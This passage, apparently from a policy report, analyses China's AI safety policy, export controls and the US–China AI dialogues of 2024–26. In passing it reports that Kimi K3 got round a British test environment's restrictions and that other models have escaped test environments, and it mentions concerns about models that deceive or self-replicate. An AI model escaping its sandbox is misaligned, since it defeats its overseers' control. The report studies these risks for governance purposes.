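Moonshot, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 during the same conference at which Xi warned about loss of control. K3 was one of the most capable open models in the world, and the state did not visibly examine it before release. ChinaTalk's writers noted that Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 in much the same way, and that the government did not seem to check new models for cyber or biological abilities. They added that developers talk to regulators regularly and informally, and would probably seek quiet approval for a model they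 knew to be dangerous. Officials may therefore have known more about K3 than they showed. In August, K3 got round the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, which is one of the behaviours TC260 warned about a month later.

Chinese companies have since taken some precautions of their own. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it postponed releasing the weights and limited the most sensitive hacking features to vetted security partners. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

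In October Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. There is no clear public evidence that the state asked for the change. A week before the release, the Commerce Ministry had proposed banning exports of AI that is very good at writing attack code, but Moonshot must have chosen its training data well before the proposal. Officials had been meeting AI companies about export restrictions since at least July, and could have raised the matter in those meetings. Moonshot also had a commercial reason, because foreign customers might avoid a model known for helping hackers.

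### New controls on exporting AI

According to RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report of 7 July, officials and companies discussed licensing or limiting exports of advanced models, both open and closed. They also discussed making it an offence under the National Security Law to steal or leak Chinese model technology.

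On 16 October, the ministries of commerce and science proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of controlled exports. The proposal would ban the export of some and require licences for the rest. Alex Colville explains in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the ban would cover AI with a high success rate at generating malicious code, escaping sandboxes or replicating itself. Frontier models would need a licence if they had at least two trillion parameters (as Kimi K3 does), took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, or ranked in the top ten on a leaderboard.

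The Commerce Ministry gave safety as its reason for the draft export curbs. Its spokesperson cited the danger of non-state actors attacking critical infrastructure and said the government wanted to keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). If the draft takes effect, it will put sandbox escape and self-replication into a binding Chinese rule with technical thresholds, which none of the safety frameworks has done.

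But the draft would only stop such a model from leaving the country. A model that can break out of its test environment is as dangerous inside China as outside it, so an export ban does little to prevent loss of control. It suits a government that wants to keep hackers abroad from using Chinese models against China, or to keep valuable technology at home. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that Beijing has recently used the same list for rare earths and battery materials, where China's dominance gives it leverage over other countries.

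The controls may not burden Chinese companies much either. Technology already in the public domain is exempt, and the government has promised streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source AI. Colville thinks the main question is whether the controls will be extra paperwork or a new way to restrict Chinese open-source AI. For now, exporters only have to register with the ministry before they transfer listed technologies. This requirement took effect immediately, although the law firm Akin wrote on 20 November that it was still unclear which activities companies had to register (*New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions*, 2026). The requirement did not prevent Moonshot from publishing the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

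### Why Beijing will not slow down

Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun dismissed talk of an AI threat as fearmongering on 14 September. The next day he said governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The two statements are compatible because, as Zhao pointed out, the first was about how Americans had presented the issue, and in it Guo took no position on any particular mechanism for slowing down.

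Xi did not agree to a slowdown when he visited Washington later that month. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026), an opinion piece in The Brussels Times, argues that he had good reasons, because Chinese models are catching up and China is adding electricity supply much faster than the United States. A limit now, it argues, would take effect just as China's advantages began to matter.

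Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has suggested that Chinese developers may need to speed up before they can "feel the risks" that worry American companies, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). Huawei sells AI chips, so Xu would benefit from faster development. Some Chinese developers already seem to feel the risks. The same article mentions a paper co-authored by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, which warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy".

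The table places these developments on the five-step ladder of influence: the agenda (1), beliefs (2), official documents (3), binding rules or routine testing (4), and restraint that requires sacrifice (5). It shows how far Beijing has moved, regardless of the cause.

| Development | Type | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Third Plenum decision and Xi's speeches, 2024–26 | Words | 3, and weak evidence of 2 |
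| Xi's remarks to Trump, November 2026 | Words | 1, because they offer discussion |
| The three safety frameworks | Words | 3, in growing detail |
| Rules on public AI services | Rules | 4 for content, but not for frontier dangers |
| Guidelines on agents, May 2026 | Rules | Between 3 and 4, with duties but no set test |
| Mandatory standard on agents | Rules | 4, if Beijing adopts it |
| CAICT's evaluations | Rules | Part of 4, because they are regular but voluntary |
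| Export registration and draft controls | Rules | 4 for transfers abroad; 5 only if officials refuse valuable licences |
| Release of Kimi K3 | Behaviour | None |
| Precautions with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro | Behaviour | A mild form of 5, but apparently the companies' choice |
| Refusal to slow development | Behaviour | 5 rejected |

### Does Beijing mean it?

MIRI reads the official statements as signs that China is willing to coordinate on AI. Its memo shows that Chinese officials, including several of the most senior people in the party, have repeatedly asked for global rules. But almost all the officials it quotes were addressing foreigners, at the United Nations, in Davos or at the conference in Shanghai. The strongest warnings about human extinction come from scientists such as Yi Zeng, who do not decide policy. No official in the memo offers to halt or slow Chinese AI, which MIRI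 would need from Beijing.

Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk suspects that Xi's Shanghai speech was "barbarian handling", or telling foreigners what they want to hear. He compares it with Xi's 2017 Davos speech, in which Xi presented China as a counterweight to Trump's tariffs. Beijing soon put economic pressure on South Korea, Japan and Australia over security disputes. Colville's newsletter, AI Under Heaven, similarly calls the Shanghai conference a "shopfront" for international audiences.

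Schneider is most critical, however, of Xi's promise of openness. He doubts that Xi would give the world a Chinese model that rivalled the best American ones at hacking. In July he gave a 65 percent chance that Beijing would share such a model first with ministries and trusted companies, a 15 percent chance that the state would keep it for itself, and a 20 percent chance of a normal release. So he expects Beijing, in its own interest, to take the danger of misuse seriously enough to act on it. His colleagues gave different odds, and one thought secrecy was the most likely outcome.

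Xi has also raised the risks with mainly domestic audiences. He warned about the dangers of new technology at two Politburo study sessions, which outsiders see only in summary. Sheehan and Singer concluded that the 2025 framework was mainly for Chinese regulators and developers. The CAC had published it during China's annual cybersecurity week instead of at the UN General Assembly a week later, and the previous version had already led to Chinese standards. The 2026 version came out at that year's cybersecurity week in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Guo cited it the next day when journalists asked about American warnings, so Beijing can use one document for both domestic and foreign audiences.

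The concern about misuse looks real, and so does the concern about loss of control among the people who write standards. It is harder to tell how much Xi worries about loss of control. The mandatory standard on agents should provide better evidence, because it will be technical, domestic and of little use for impressing foreigners. If it requires labs to test for sandbox escape before release, and covers models they use only internally, Beijing will have given something up for safety.

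Even if Beijing takes the danger seriously, it may not want to address it jointly. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium thinks only a major security incident could change Beijing's mind about open-weight releases. Based on how Beijing handled Covid-19, she expects it would close itself off rather than share what had happened, according to the Trivium China Podcast.

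## What have the official talks changed?

The official talks have produced a public commitment on nuclear weapons, a regular dialogue between the United States and China, and a promised channel for reporting AI incidents. They have not visibly changed what Chinese developers have to do. The agreements so far have required Beijing to give up very little, and some only set out what the two governments will discuss next.

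### How AI safety got on the agenda

At first Beijing did not want to discuss AI safety. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China in Biden's White House, told ChinaTalk that the administration pushed hard to have the two leaders talk about it and that Beijing gave the idea the "cold shoulder". Chinese officials were unhappy about export controls and disliked having the conversation while competition over AI was intensifying. They eventually agreed, and Biden and Xi discussed AI safety, as did Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi.

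Gewirtz leaves open whether the Americans persuaded the Chinese or just kept pressing until they agreed. In his account, Beijing noticed that the world was looking to the two strongest countries for leadership, and saw little downside in taking part. As a former US official, Gewirtz has a motive to describe American diplomacy as persuasive, so it is fairly believable when he claims less for it. His account also resembles Johnston's explanation that China signed the nuclear test ban mainly out of concern for its reputation.

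### Geneva, May 2024

Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team in Geneva. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), like McGuire, call the meeting a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese diplomats. They blame this mismatch for the drift into politics and trade, including the Chinese complaints about chip controls.

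The mismatch may have been smaller than this suggests, because Chinese regulators also took part, and Chhabra and Center held policy jobs. Neither government published the technical material the Americans presented, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone in Beijing studied it afterwards.

No second round followed the Geneva talks. Biden remained in office for eight months after Geneva and his administration wanted a dialogue, so Beijing's lack of enthusiasm probably explains why there was no second round in that period. After Trump took office in January 2025, Washington was largely responsible. According to Gewirtz, Vice-President JD Vance and other senior officials mocked AI safety and did not want a dialogue about it.

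### Did talks produce the nuclear statement?

In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the clearest limit on AI use that both countries' leaders have publicly accepted.

MacCarthy and Schonander doubt that either side gave anything up. In their account, each government kept humans in charge for its own reasons, neither made its policy depend on the other's, and the negotiators worked out only when and where to announce the policy. This is plausible because the United States had already adopted the policy in 2022, and the Chinese Communist Party, which insists on commanding the army itself, is unlikely to want software to decide on nuclear war.

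Still, the announcement may have changed something. American officials had publicly asked China and Russia for such a statement in May 2024, and China did not make one until Xi met Biden six months later. A Chinese general who wants to automate part of a launch decision now has to contradict Xi's words, which is a real obstacle in a system where officials quote the leader to win arguments.

The statement has obvious gaps. A human could make the final decision while relying entirely on an AI system's judgement that missiles were on their way. There is also no procedure for checking that either side keeps its word.

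The talks therefore seem to have produced the announcement, which may have made an existing policy harder to abandon. There is no good evidence that either government learned from the talks about a danger it had not already seen. The announcement is a poor precedent for frontier AI because the Americans would be asking Beijing to adopt safeguards it does not yet have.

### The talks resume in 2026

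By the Beijing summit of May 2026, the US government had changed its mind, largely because of Mythos. Just before the summit, Matt Sheehan told ChinaTalk that the Americans seemed to be the ones pushing AI safety, though he had no inside information. Bessent then promised a "protocol" for keeping models away from non-state actors. On 19 May, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, a weaker commitment than the protocol Bessent had promised.

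The two sides took four months to meet for the dialogue. In July MacCarthy and Schonander mentioned a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, and worried that this would make the meeting more political. They quoted Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who thought such a senior figure would help only if both sides also brought people who understood AI and cybersecurity.

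He Lifeng came instead, and met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York on Sunday 20 September. The state news agency's report, carried by China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has four paragraphs on the meeting and mentions AI only in the last, which is one sentence long. The Commerce Ministry's announcement four days later also had one sentence on AI, after a list of trade results, according to Global Times.

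Berkowitz reported that Bessent concentrated on creating a channel for AI incidents, and eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026) confirms that the two sides discussed one that Sunday. They did not get much further. Someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side said that time had been very short and that the governments would take up concrete issues in November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account that belongs to China's state broadcaster.

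The two delegations were better matched than in Geneva, but the officials named in public were all responsible for trade and finance. Technical staff may also have attended. If they did not, the delegations were better matched only because the governments had left out the experts.

### What the leaders agreed in Washington

After Xi's visit to Washington later that week, both governments published their results. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost identical. In both, the countries set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agree to create a communication channel for incidents. Negotiators probably settled the wording together, so the texts are firmer evidence of what Beijing accepted than an American official's account of a conversation.

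The texts differ in small ways. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November 2026, and China's State Council promised it "in" November. The White House also wrote "SI", for super intelligence, where the State Council wrote "AI". According to Berkowitz, the White House announced that the two sides had agreed to use "SI". The disagreement is trivial, but it shows that Washington may announce more on Xi's behalf than Beijing will put in writing.

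CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the leaders also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, but it reported no major breakthroughs. Neither government accepted any limit on developing AI. The Straits Times reported that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

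### A channel without rules

The September texts did not specify which incidents the governments would report through the channel, or what they would tell each other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo said each government would first have to make its own big AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He expected that threshold to cover AI agents that break into websites. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Chan's version, neither government would have to report an agent that broke into a foreign computer but did no damage.

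The Chinese side had its own ideas about what the channel needed. Yuyuan Tantian listed three directions for the November session:

- Grading risks. The two countries would discuss what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour count as serious loss of control.
- Reporting incidents. They would settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if someone fails to report.
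- Wider participation. China would take a full part in discussions of AI, and more countries would have a say.

The list is more specific than anything Beijing's diplomats had said publicly about the dialogue. The reporting proposal is also quite demanding, since it includes consequences for breaking the rules. Such a proposal would make sense for a government worried about loss of control, but also for one that wanted early news of American failures, because American models caused most of the known escapes from test environments.

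China's standards committee had already published a five-grade risk scale in 2025, so the idea of grading risks was not a response to American arguments in New York. If the two governments adopt a common scale, it may well be based on the Chinese one, in which case the talks would have influenced Washington more than Beijing.

The call for wider participation matches what Guo Jiakun told reporters on 28 September. Xinhua reported that he wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. The Trump administration had no interest in giving the UN that role.

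Bessent described the American agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times, he expected the two sides to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He said the dialogue should also prevent misunderstandings between the two countries. The incident channel was the only item clearly on both his agenda and the Chinese one. The other items could still be compatible, because officials can hardly grade a model's dangers without testing it.

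### Two accounts of Shenzhen

The leaders were due to discuss the details of the incident channel in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Jornal do Comércio's *Xi pede cooperação dos EUA para manter IA sob controle humano* (2026). There is no public sign that they settled those details. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted that the Chinese foreign ministry described no specific safety mechanism. It reported that, in the ministry's account, Xi asked for coordination against AI safety risks and Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence". Gewirtz had expected much the same of the leaders in May. He thought they would agree that AI matters and leave others to work out what to do.

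The White House had not yet published its own account of the meeting when Bloomberg reported on it in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The American version therefore comes from what Trump and Bessent told audiences and journalists, and it is unclear. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of super intelligence, which he called "almost completely good", VOA reported. In a Fox News interview published the same day, he said he and Xi both wanted AI regulation for safety and would work together on reasonable rules, according to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*.

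The two statements do not strictly contradict each other. A president can reject worldwide rules and still want national ones, or a deal with one rival. But a Chinese official trying to work out whether Washington would agree to AI rules could cite Trump to support either answer.

In the CNBC interview where he claimed an agreement on military AI, Bessent described its scope in two ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", The Straits Times reported. The first version would cover a drone that picks its own target, but the second might not.

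According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. Volny asks in the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or must confirm every strike. If Xi did agree, the understanding would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which both leaders publicly affirmed but which covers only nuclear weapons.

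### Did the November session take place?

Taiwanese news site UDN reported that the two governments had confirmed 27 November for the next session. By 10 November their teams were working out the agenda and participant list, online and in person. On 24 November, five days after the leaders met in Shenzhen, Caixin still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month, so the leaders' meeting had apparently not replaced it.

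It is unclear whether officials met on the 27th, and if they did, who attended. A farm trade working group that came out of the same summits met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's Commerce Ministry announced the meeting the next day, according to Global Times' *1st meeting of agricultural working group under China-US Board of Trade*. The ministry had also announced September's AI talks within days. The lack of a similar public record for an AI session in late November suggests a delay, but only weakly, because governments may keep talks about security quieter than talks about farm goods.

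A session in December would not necessarily mean that the process had failed, because the September agreement, according to UDN, allowed the next round to take place any time in the fourth quarter. But both governments specified November in their official texts, and missing that date would suggest that the dialogue was not a high priority for at least one of them.

There is no public evidence that the incident channel works either. A successful private warning might leave no public trace, but the reporting rules behind it should, because AI companies would need to know what to report. Without such rules, a phone line could still help in a crisis both governments had already noticed, but it would help less with an incident that a company had not disclosed.

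### Chips and sanctions

The United States kept pressuring China's AI industry during the talks. In September, shortly before the New York round, the US government accused Chinese companies in an advisory of distilling American models. The rule against renting advanced chips abroad came on 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen.

The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent therefore leads both the American side of the AI dialogue and a department that helped write the latest chip restrictions. In his CNBC interview, he described the agreement on military AI, then said that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models and that Washington had curtailed remote access to chips. The interview would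 have supported the view of anyone in Beijing who already suspected that American safety talk was a form of containment.

The Treasury has also imposed sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups for allegedly stealing trade secrets. China's Commerce Ministry complained about the sanctions and the chip rule on 1 December and called the theft allegations baseless, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*.

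China was also excluded from the main defensive effort against the danger that had revived the talks. Anthropic gave about 150 organisations in 15 countries access to Mythos so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. As of July none of them was Chinese, and Dario Amodei had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. Washington was therefore asking Beijing to worry about a threat while an American company withheld the best available defence. The refusal is understandable, because a tool for finding flaws also helps attackers.

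Beijing kept talking anyway, though it sometimes cancels dialogues in protest. In July 2024, it suspended nuclear arms control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. This November, it threatened countermeasures over the chip rule, but a day later Xi broke with decades of precedent by welcoming Trump at the airport.

Beijing may have kept up the AI dialogue because it values the talks themselves or because it values good relations with Trump. In The Straits Times' report, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, called Trump "Xi's best option" and said that China needed to stop the spiral of export controls. If the second explanation is right, Beijing would continue an AI dialogue that Trump wanted even if it expected to learn nothing from it. The dialogue's survival so far fits both explanations, so a better test would be whether Beijing still sent people to the AI sessions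 after relations with Trump broke down.

### What Miami might add

Trump has said that Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to the Russian report *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (АиФ, 2026). It would be their fourth meeting of the year. Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* that Washington had cut back the summit's agenda by July, and that sources described the event as a backdrop for a meeting between the two leaders.

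The leaders could use Miami to announce rules for the incident channel or a date for the next session, but they will also need time for trade. Their trade truce expires on 10 January unless they extend it, and they have not set a start date for tariff cuts they agreed earlier. Beijing also expects the new Congress to push for tighter chip controls in January, according to William Yang of the International Crisis Group. Both leaders therefore have a reason to show progress in Miami, and a general statement on AI would be an easy way to do it. Such a statement would be weak evidence of how seriously Beijing takes the risk unless it included details such as a deadline for reporting an incident.

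### How far up the ladder?

The table shows who seems to have asked for each result and how far it moved Beijing on the five-step ladder of influence.

| Result | Who seems to have asked for it | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Official talks in 2024 and 2026 | Washington, both times | 1 |
| Nuclear statement | Washington | 3, but on a policy that China probably already followed |
| Incident channel | Washington, though Beijing wants detailed reporting rules | 3 on paper, and 4 if Beijing makes companies report |
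| Exchange of testing practices | Washington | 1 until it happens, after which it could affect beliefs |
| Common risk grades | Beijing | 1 |
| Human involvement in military AI decisions | Unclear | None that Beijing has confirmed in writing |

Washington asked for most of these results, and Beijing accepted them when it had to give up little. Nothing in the table has reached step 5, costly restraint. The incident channel will reach step 4 only if Beijing adds binding rules, which it has not yet announced. Changes in belief, step 2, are the hardest to judge because the Chinese delegates have not said publicly whether the meetings changed their minds.

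China's domestic rules also changed during these years, but there is little evidence that the talks caused the changes. China published the guidelines on AI agents and the third version of the safety framework before the New York round, and officials were already discussing export controls with companies by then. The Geneva meeting took place four months before the first version of the framework, early enough to influence it. However, nobody has shown that any passage came from that meeting, and Chinese scientists were already warning about the same dangers.

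### Whom Beijing sent and what it asked for

The bureaucratic model has best predicted China's delegations. In Geneva, the ministry that deals with the United States took the lead, and other agencies were represented. In New York, China sent He Lifeng, Bessent's usual counterpart. Cai Qi, a trusted party figure who could defend the official line, would have fitted the ideological model better. But He Lifeng is an old associate of Xi's, so his selection is only weak evidence against that model.

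The realist model predicted the complaints in Geneva about chips, but it fits less well with the list that Yuyuan Tantian published, which does not mention chips. That omission counts a little against McGuire's view that Beijing uses safety talks to seek technology. But it is only one list, from a state media account, and He Lifeng can raise chips in the trade talks he also leads. The governments have put the same two men in charge of both sets of talks, which makes it hard to tell whether Beijing's interest in AI safety is separate from its interest in chips.

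At a panel discussion reported by VOA, McGuire said that September's limited outcome might be close to the most that US–China relations would allow. Nothing since then has clearly gone beyond it, which gives his view some support. He also accepted that a dialogue could help both governments understand the risks, and the exchange on testing would be the best chance to find out whether it does.

Sheehan said in May that he had very low expectations of a hotline on which the two sides would call each other as soon as something went wrong. The two sides have since agreed to create a hotline, but they have not agreed on what would require either of them to call. The next development to watch for is a Chinese rule requiring AI companies to tell the government when a model escapes its operators' control. If Beijing adopted such a rule to make the hotline work, it would be the first binding Chinese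 measure on loss of control that outsiders could trace to the official talks.

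## What moved Beijing: unofficial dialogues, Chinese scientists or dangerous models?

The official talks explain little of the change in Beijing's language on AI risk, so most of it must have other causes. The most likely are unofficial dialogues with foreigners, the work of China's own scientists, and events such as the announcement of Mythos. Each would leave different evidence. If the dialogues mattered, a phrase or proposal should appear in one of them before it appears in an official Chinese text. If Chinese scientists mattered, officials should rely on Chinese tests and advice, including on points that foreigners had not raised. If events mattered, policy should change soon after an event and in the area it concerned.

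The causes are hard to separate because the same few people hold several roles. Xue Lan of Tsinghua advises the State Council, has signed warnings with Western scientists, and helped build China's AI safety institute. US Senator Bernie Sanders recently invited him and Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, to a public discussion of AI safety, according to Geopolitechs. When Xue tells an official that AI could escape human control, outsiders can't tell how much of that he learned abroad.

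### What participants say the dialogues achieved

At least eight unofficial or semi-official dialogues on AI between Chinese and Western experts took place between 2022 and the spring of 2024. One of the longest-running began after a peace forum in Beijing in July 2019, when the Brookings Institution approached Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who leads Tsinghua's security centre. The two institutions met for the first round that October and had completed 11 rounds by January 2025. The participants soon found they were using the same words for different things, so they wrote a glossary of AI terms and published it in August 2024.

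Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the American side, suggested that the dialogue helped produce the leaders' statement on nuclear weapons. In the Brookings webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), he said the participants had agreed that humans should control nuclear launches and were proud that Biden and Xi then endorsed the principle. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation funds the dialogue, credited the glossary for the leaders' progress.

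Kahl and Forrest both have a stake in the dialogue's reputation, and Beijing had also heard the proposal from the US government. The dialogue could still have helped by letting Chinese experts judge whether the Americans meant it. No Chinese official has said that it helped. Xiao Qian, a Chinese participant since the beginning, told the same webinar that the experts had come to understand and trust one another, but that tension between the two countries had limited their progress. Her account is easier to believe because she had good reason to claim more for the dialogue.

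R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a former Obama White House official, also makes modest claims for these dialogues. Drawing on seven years of such meetings, he said in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues", so outsiders explore where the two countries' policies might overlap. Governments can then use the ideas or deny any connection with them. He did not name a Chinese policy that had resulted from the meetings. Confidentiality might explain that, but someone defending the dialogues against sceptics would surely want to cite an example.

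A bolder claim comes from a separate series of dialogues that met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time of the Geneva talks. A former American official anonymously told DefenseScoop (*Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, 2024) that without unofficial dialogues, AI would probably not have been among the seven results of the Biden–Xi summit in November 2023. The official said the subject was so complicated that officials on both sides had to become comfortable with it before recommending it to their leaders. American participants debriefed their old colleagues "over a beer" and hoped the Chinese did the same. They also assumed that somebody at every meeting was collecting information on them, which the official didn't mind because an intelligence report would get the message to Beijing faster.

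This claim is only about the agenda, the lowest level of influence. It also has to fit with Julian Gewirtz's memory that Beijing resisted the subject until the White House pressed it. Perhaps the dialogues prepared American officials better than Chinese ones.

The same official described something closer to a change of mind. The group played out a scenario with two imaginary countries, in which the algorithm in a Blue-Land weapon failed and the weapon killed a Green-Land pilot. The players realised that nobody would believe it was an accident. The official called this an "eye-opener" for the Chinese participants, who had wanted to agree on broad principles and now saw that they had to discuss details. The group then drafted standards for testing AI weapons and investigating accidents. In a less successful session, a Chinese participant proposed a safety level of 75 percent. When the Americans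 objected, he asked, perhaps as a joke, whether the cost was "one dead American".

The two sides still had very different concerns about frontier AI in 2026. In the May Geopolitechs article, a participant in such exchanges wrote that the Chinese side mostly raised chip restrictions, filing requirements, content rules and copyright, while the Americans wanted to talk about models that deceive people or slip out of control. The participant found the discussions valuable because each side learned what worried the other. But if years of dialogue had changed Chinese priorities, the two sides' concerns should have overlapped more by then.

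### Looking for borrowed words

The best textual trace of influence from unofficial dialogues comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings of senior Chinese and Western scientists that Andrew Yao helps to convene. In Venice in September 2024, the scientists called for more consensus on risks and red lines, and for early-warning thresholds that would show when a model was nearing a red line. Five months later, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) presented a founding document in Paris. In its English text, the association likewise wanted scientists to reach a consensus on "risks and red lines", and it proposed "early warning thresholds" for catastrophic systems.

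That is too close to be a coincidence, and Yao was involved in both. But Singer and colleagues also reprint the Chinese version of the founding document, which calls for early warning of dangerous systems but does not mention thresholds. A threshold means somebody has to act at a certain point, so this may be a real difference, or the translator may have translated loosely. The association's name differs in a similar way, with "safety" first in English and "development" first in Chinese.

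CnAISDA has the government's support but is not a government body, and the evidence of what influenced Beijing is weaker after Paris. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi called for risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues think CnAISDA's founders may have influenced him. That is possible, but Chinese officials use much the same phrases about floods and epidemics.

A clearer case of borrowing began at an official summit in Seoul in May 2024, where leading AI companies from several countries promised to set risk thresholds and to take safety measures when a model reached them. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the time. China's AI industry alliance, which the industry ministry guides, later issued its own voluntary version, and 17 Chinese companies signed it, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. This shows that Chinese institutions will adopt a foreign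 safety idea once they can present it as their own, though this case can't be credited to an unofficial dialogue.

The source of a proposal is harder to trace than the source of a phrase. According to Concordia AI, Xiao Qian listed possible joint US–China steps in May 2026, including a way to communicate about AI incidents. In September the two governments agreed to create such a channel. Xiao had been discussing accidents and misunderstandings with Americans since 2019, so the dialogue could be one source of the idea. The Americans also asked for a channel directly. American experts at unofficial meetings have also suggested building a kill switch into frontier systems. If China ever requires one, they may want credit, but China's ambassador to the UN had already asked for a stop button in 2023.

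Chinese scholars and Chinese state media match more closely. In May, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University set out three conditions for cooperating with Washington: mutual obligations, an agenda limited to high-risk problems, and a place for developing countries. Yuyuan Tantian, the state broadcaster's account, has since made all three demands, the first two in its August principles and the third in its November list. The August post added that all participants should jointly draw the line between security threats and competition, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Cai may have influenced officials or simply described what they already thought. Either way, these are conditions for dealing with Americans and contain no new idea about how AI might go wrong.

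### China's own scientists

Some Chinese concern about losing control of AI predates most of this contact. In 2021, two years before the Bletchley summit, a science ministry advisory committee chaired by Xue published ethical norms requiring that AI always remain under human control. Foreign writing may have influenced the norms, but no foreign government was pressing China on the subject.

Yao has given the starkest warnings. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2024, he said people had found a way to create a species far more powerful than themselves, and that if they did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". Xi has sent Yao a public letter praising his scientific work. The letter makes it easier for Yao to voice his fears, though it doesn't show that Xi shares them. Zeng Yi has warned the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, and he directs a Beijing institute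 that seems to evaluate Chinese models.

These scientists got their institute partly by competing with one another. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese counterpart to the British and American institutes, and several Chinese panellists welcomed it. After the Third Plenum endorsed AI safety that July, groups in Beijing and Shanghai began presenting themselves as the natural candidate, and some put up websites. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the UN that named a Chinese research network. The government ended up supporting a coalition rather than having to choose one group.

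As of mid-2025, the association seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, while the British institute had started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 people. So the contest shows that AI safety had become a subject worth claiming in Beijing, but not that the government was ready to spend much on it.

These experts do not simply repeat what they hear abroad. When Fu Ying announced the association, she publicly disagreed with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report. Bengio had warned that releasing the weights of powerful models could lead to catastrophe. Fu replied that open models might be easier to misuse, but openness also helps people find their flaws. Her position suits Chinese companies, which lead the world in open models.

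Chinese participation may also explain why CICIR, the state security ministry's think tank, was willing to cite Bengio's report. Zeng sat on the advisory panel for the 2025 edition, and another leading Chinese scientist, Zhang Ya-Qin, was a senior adviser. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI helped write that edition and is also listed as a contributor to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). China Daily reported that the 2026 edition highlighted China's own safety framework. A security analyst in Beijing can therefore cite the report as international science that China helped produce. CICIR published its essay on 13 May, the day Trump arrived in Beijing, and used the report to argue that only China and the United States could lead the world on AI risk. That message suited the occasion, whatever CICIR believed about loss of control.

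### Testing for danger in Shanghai

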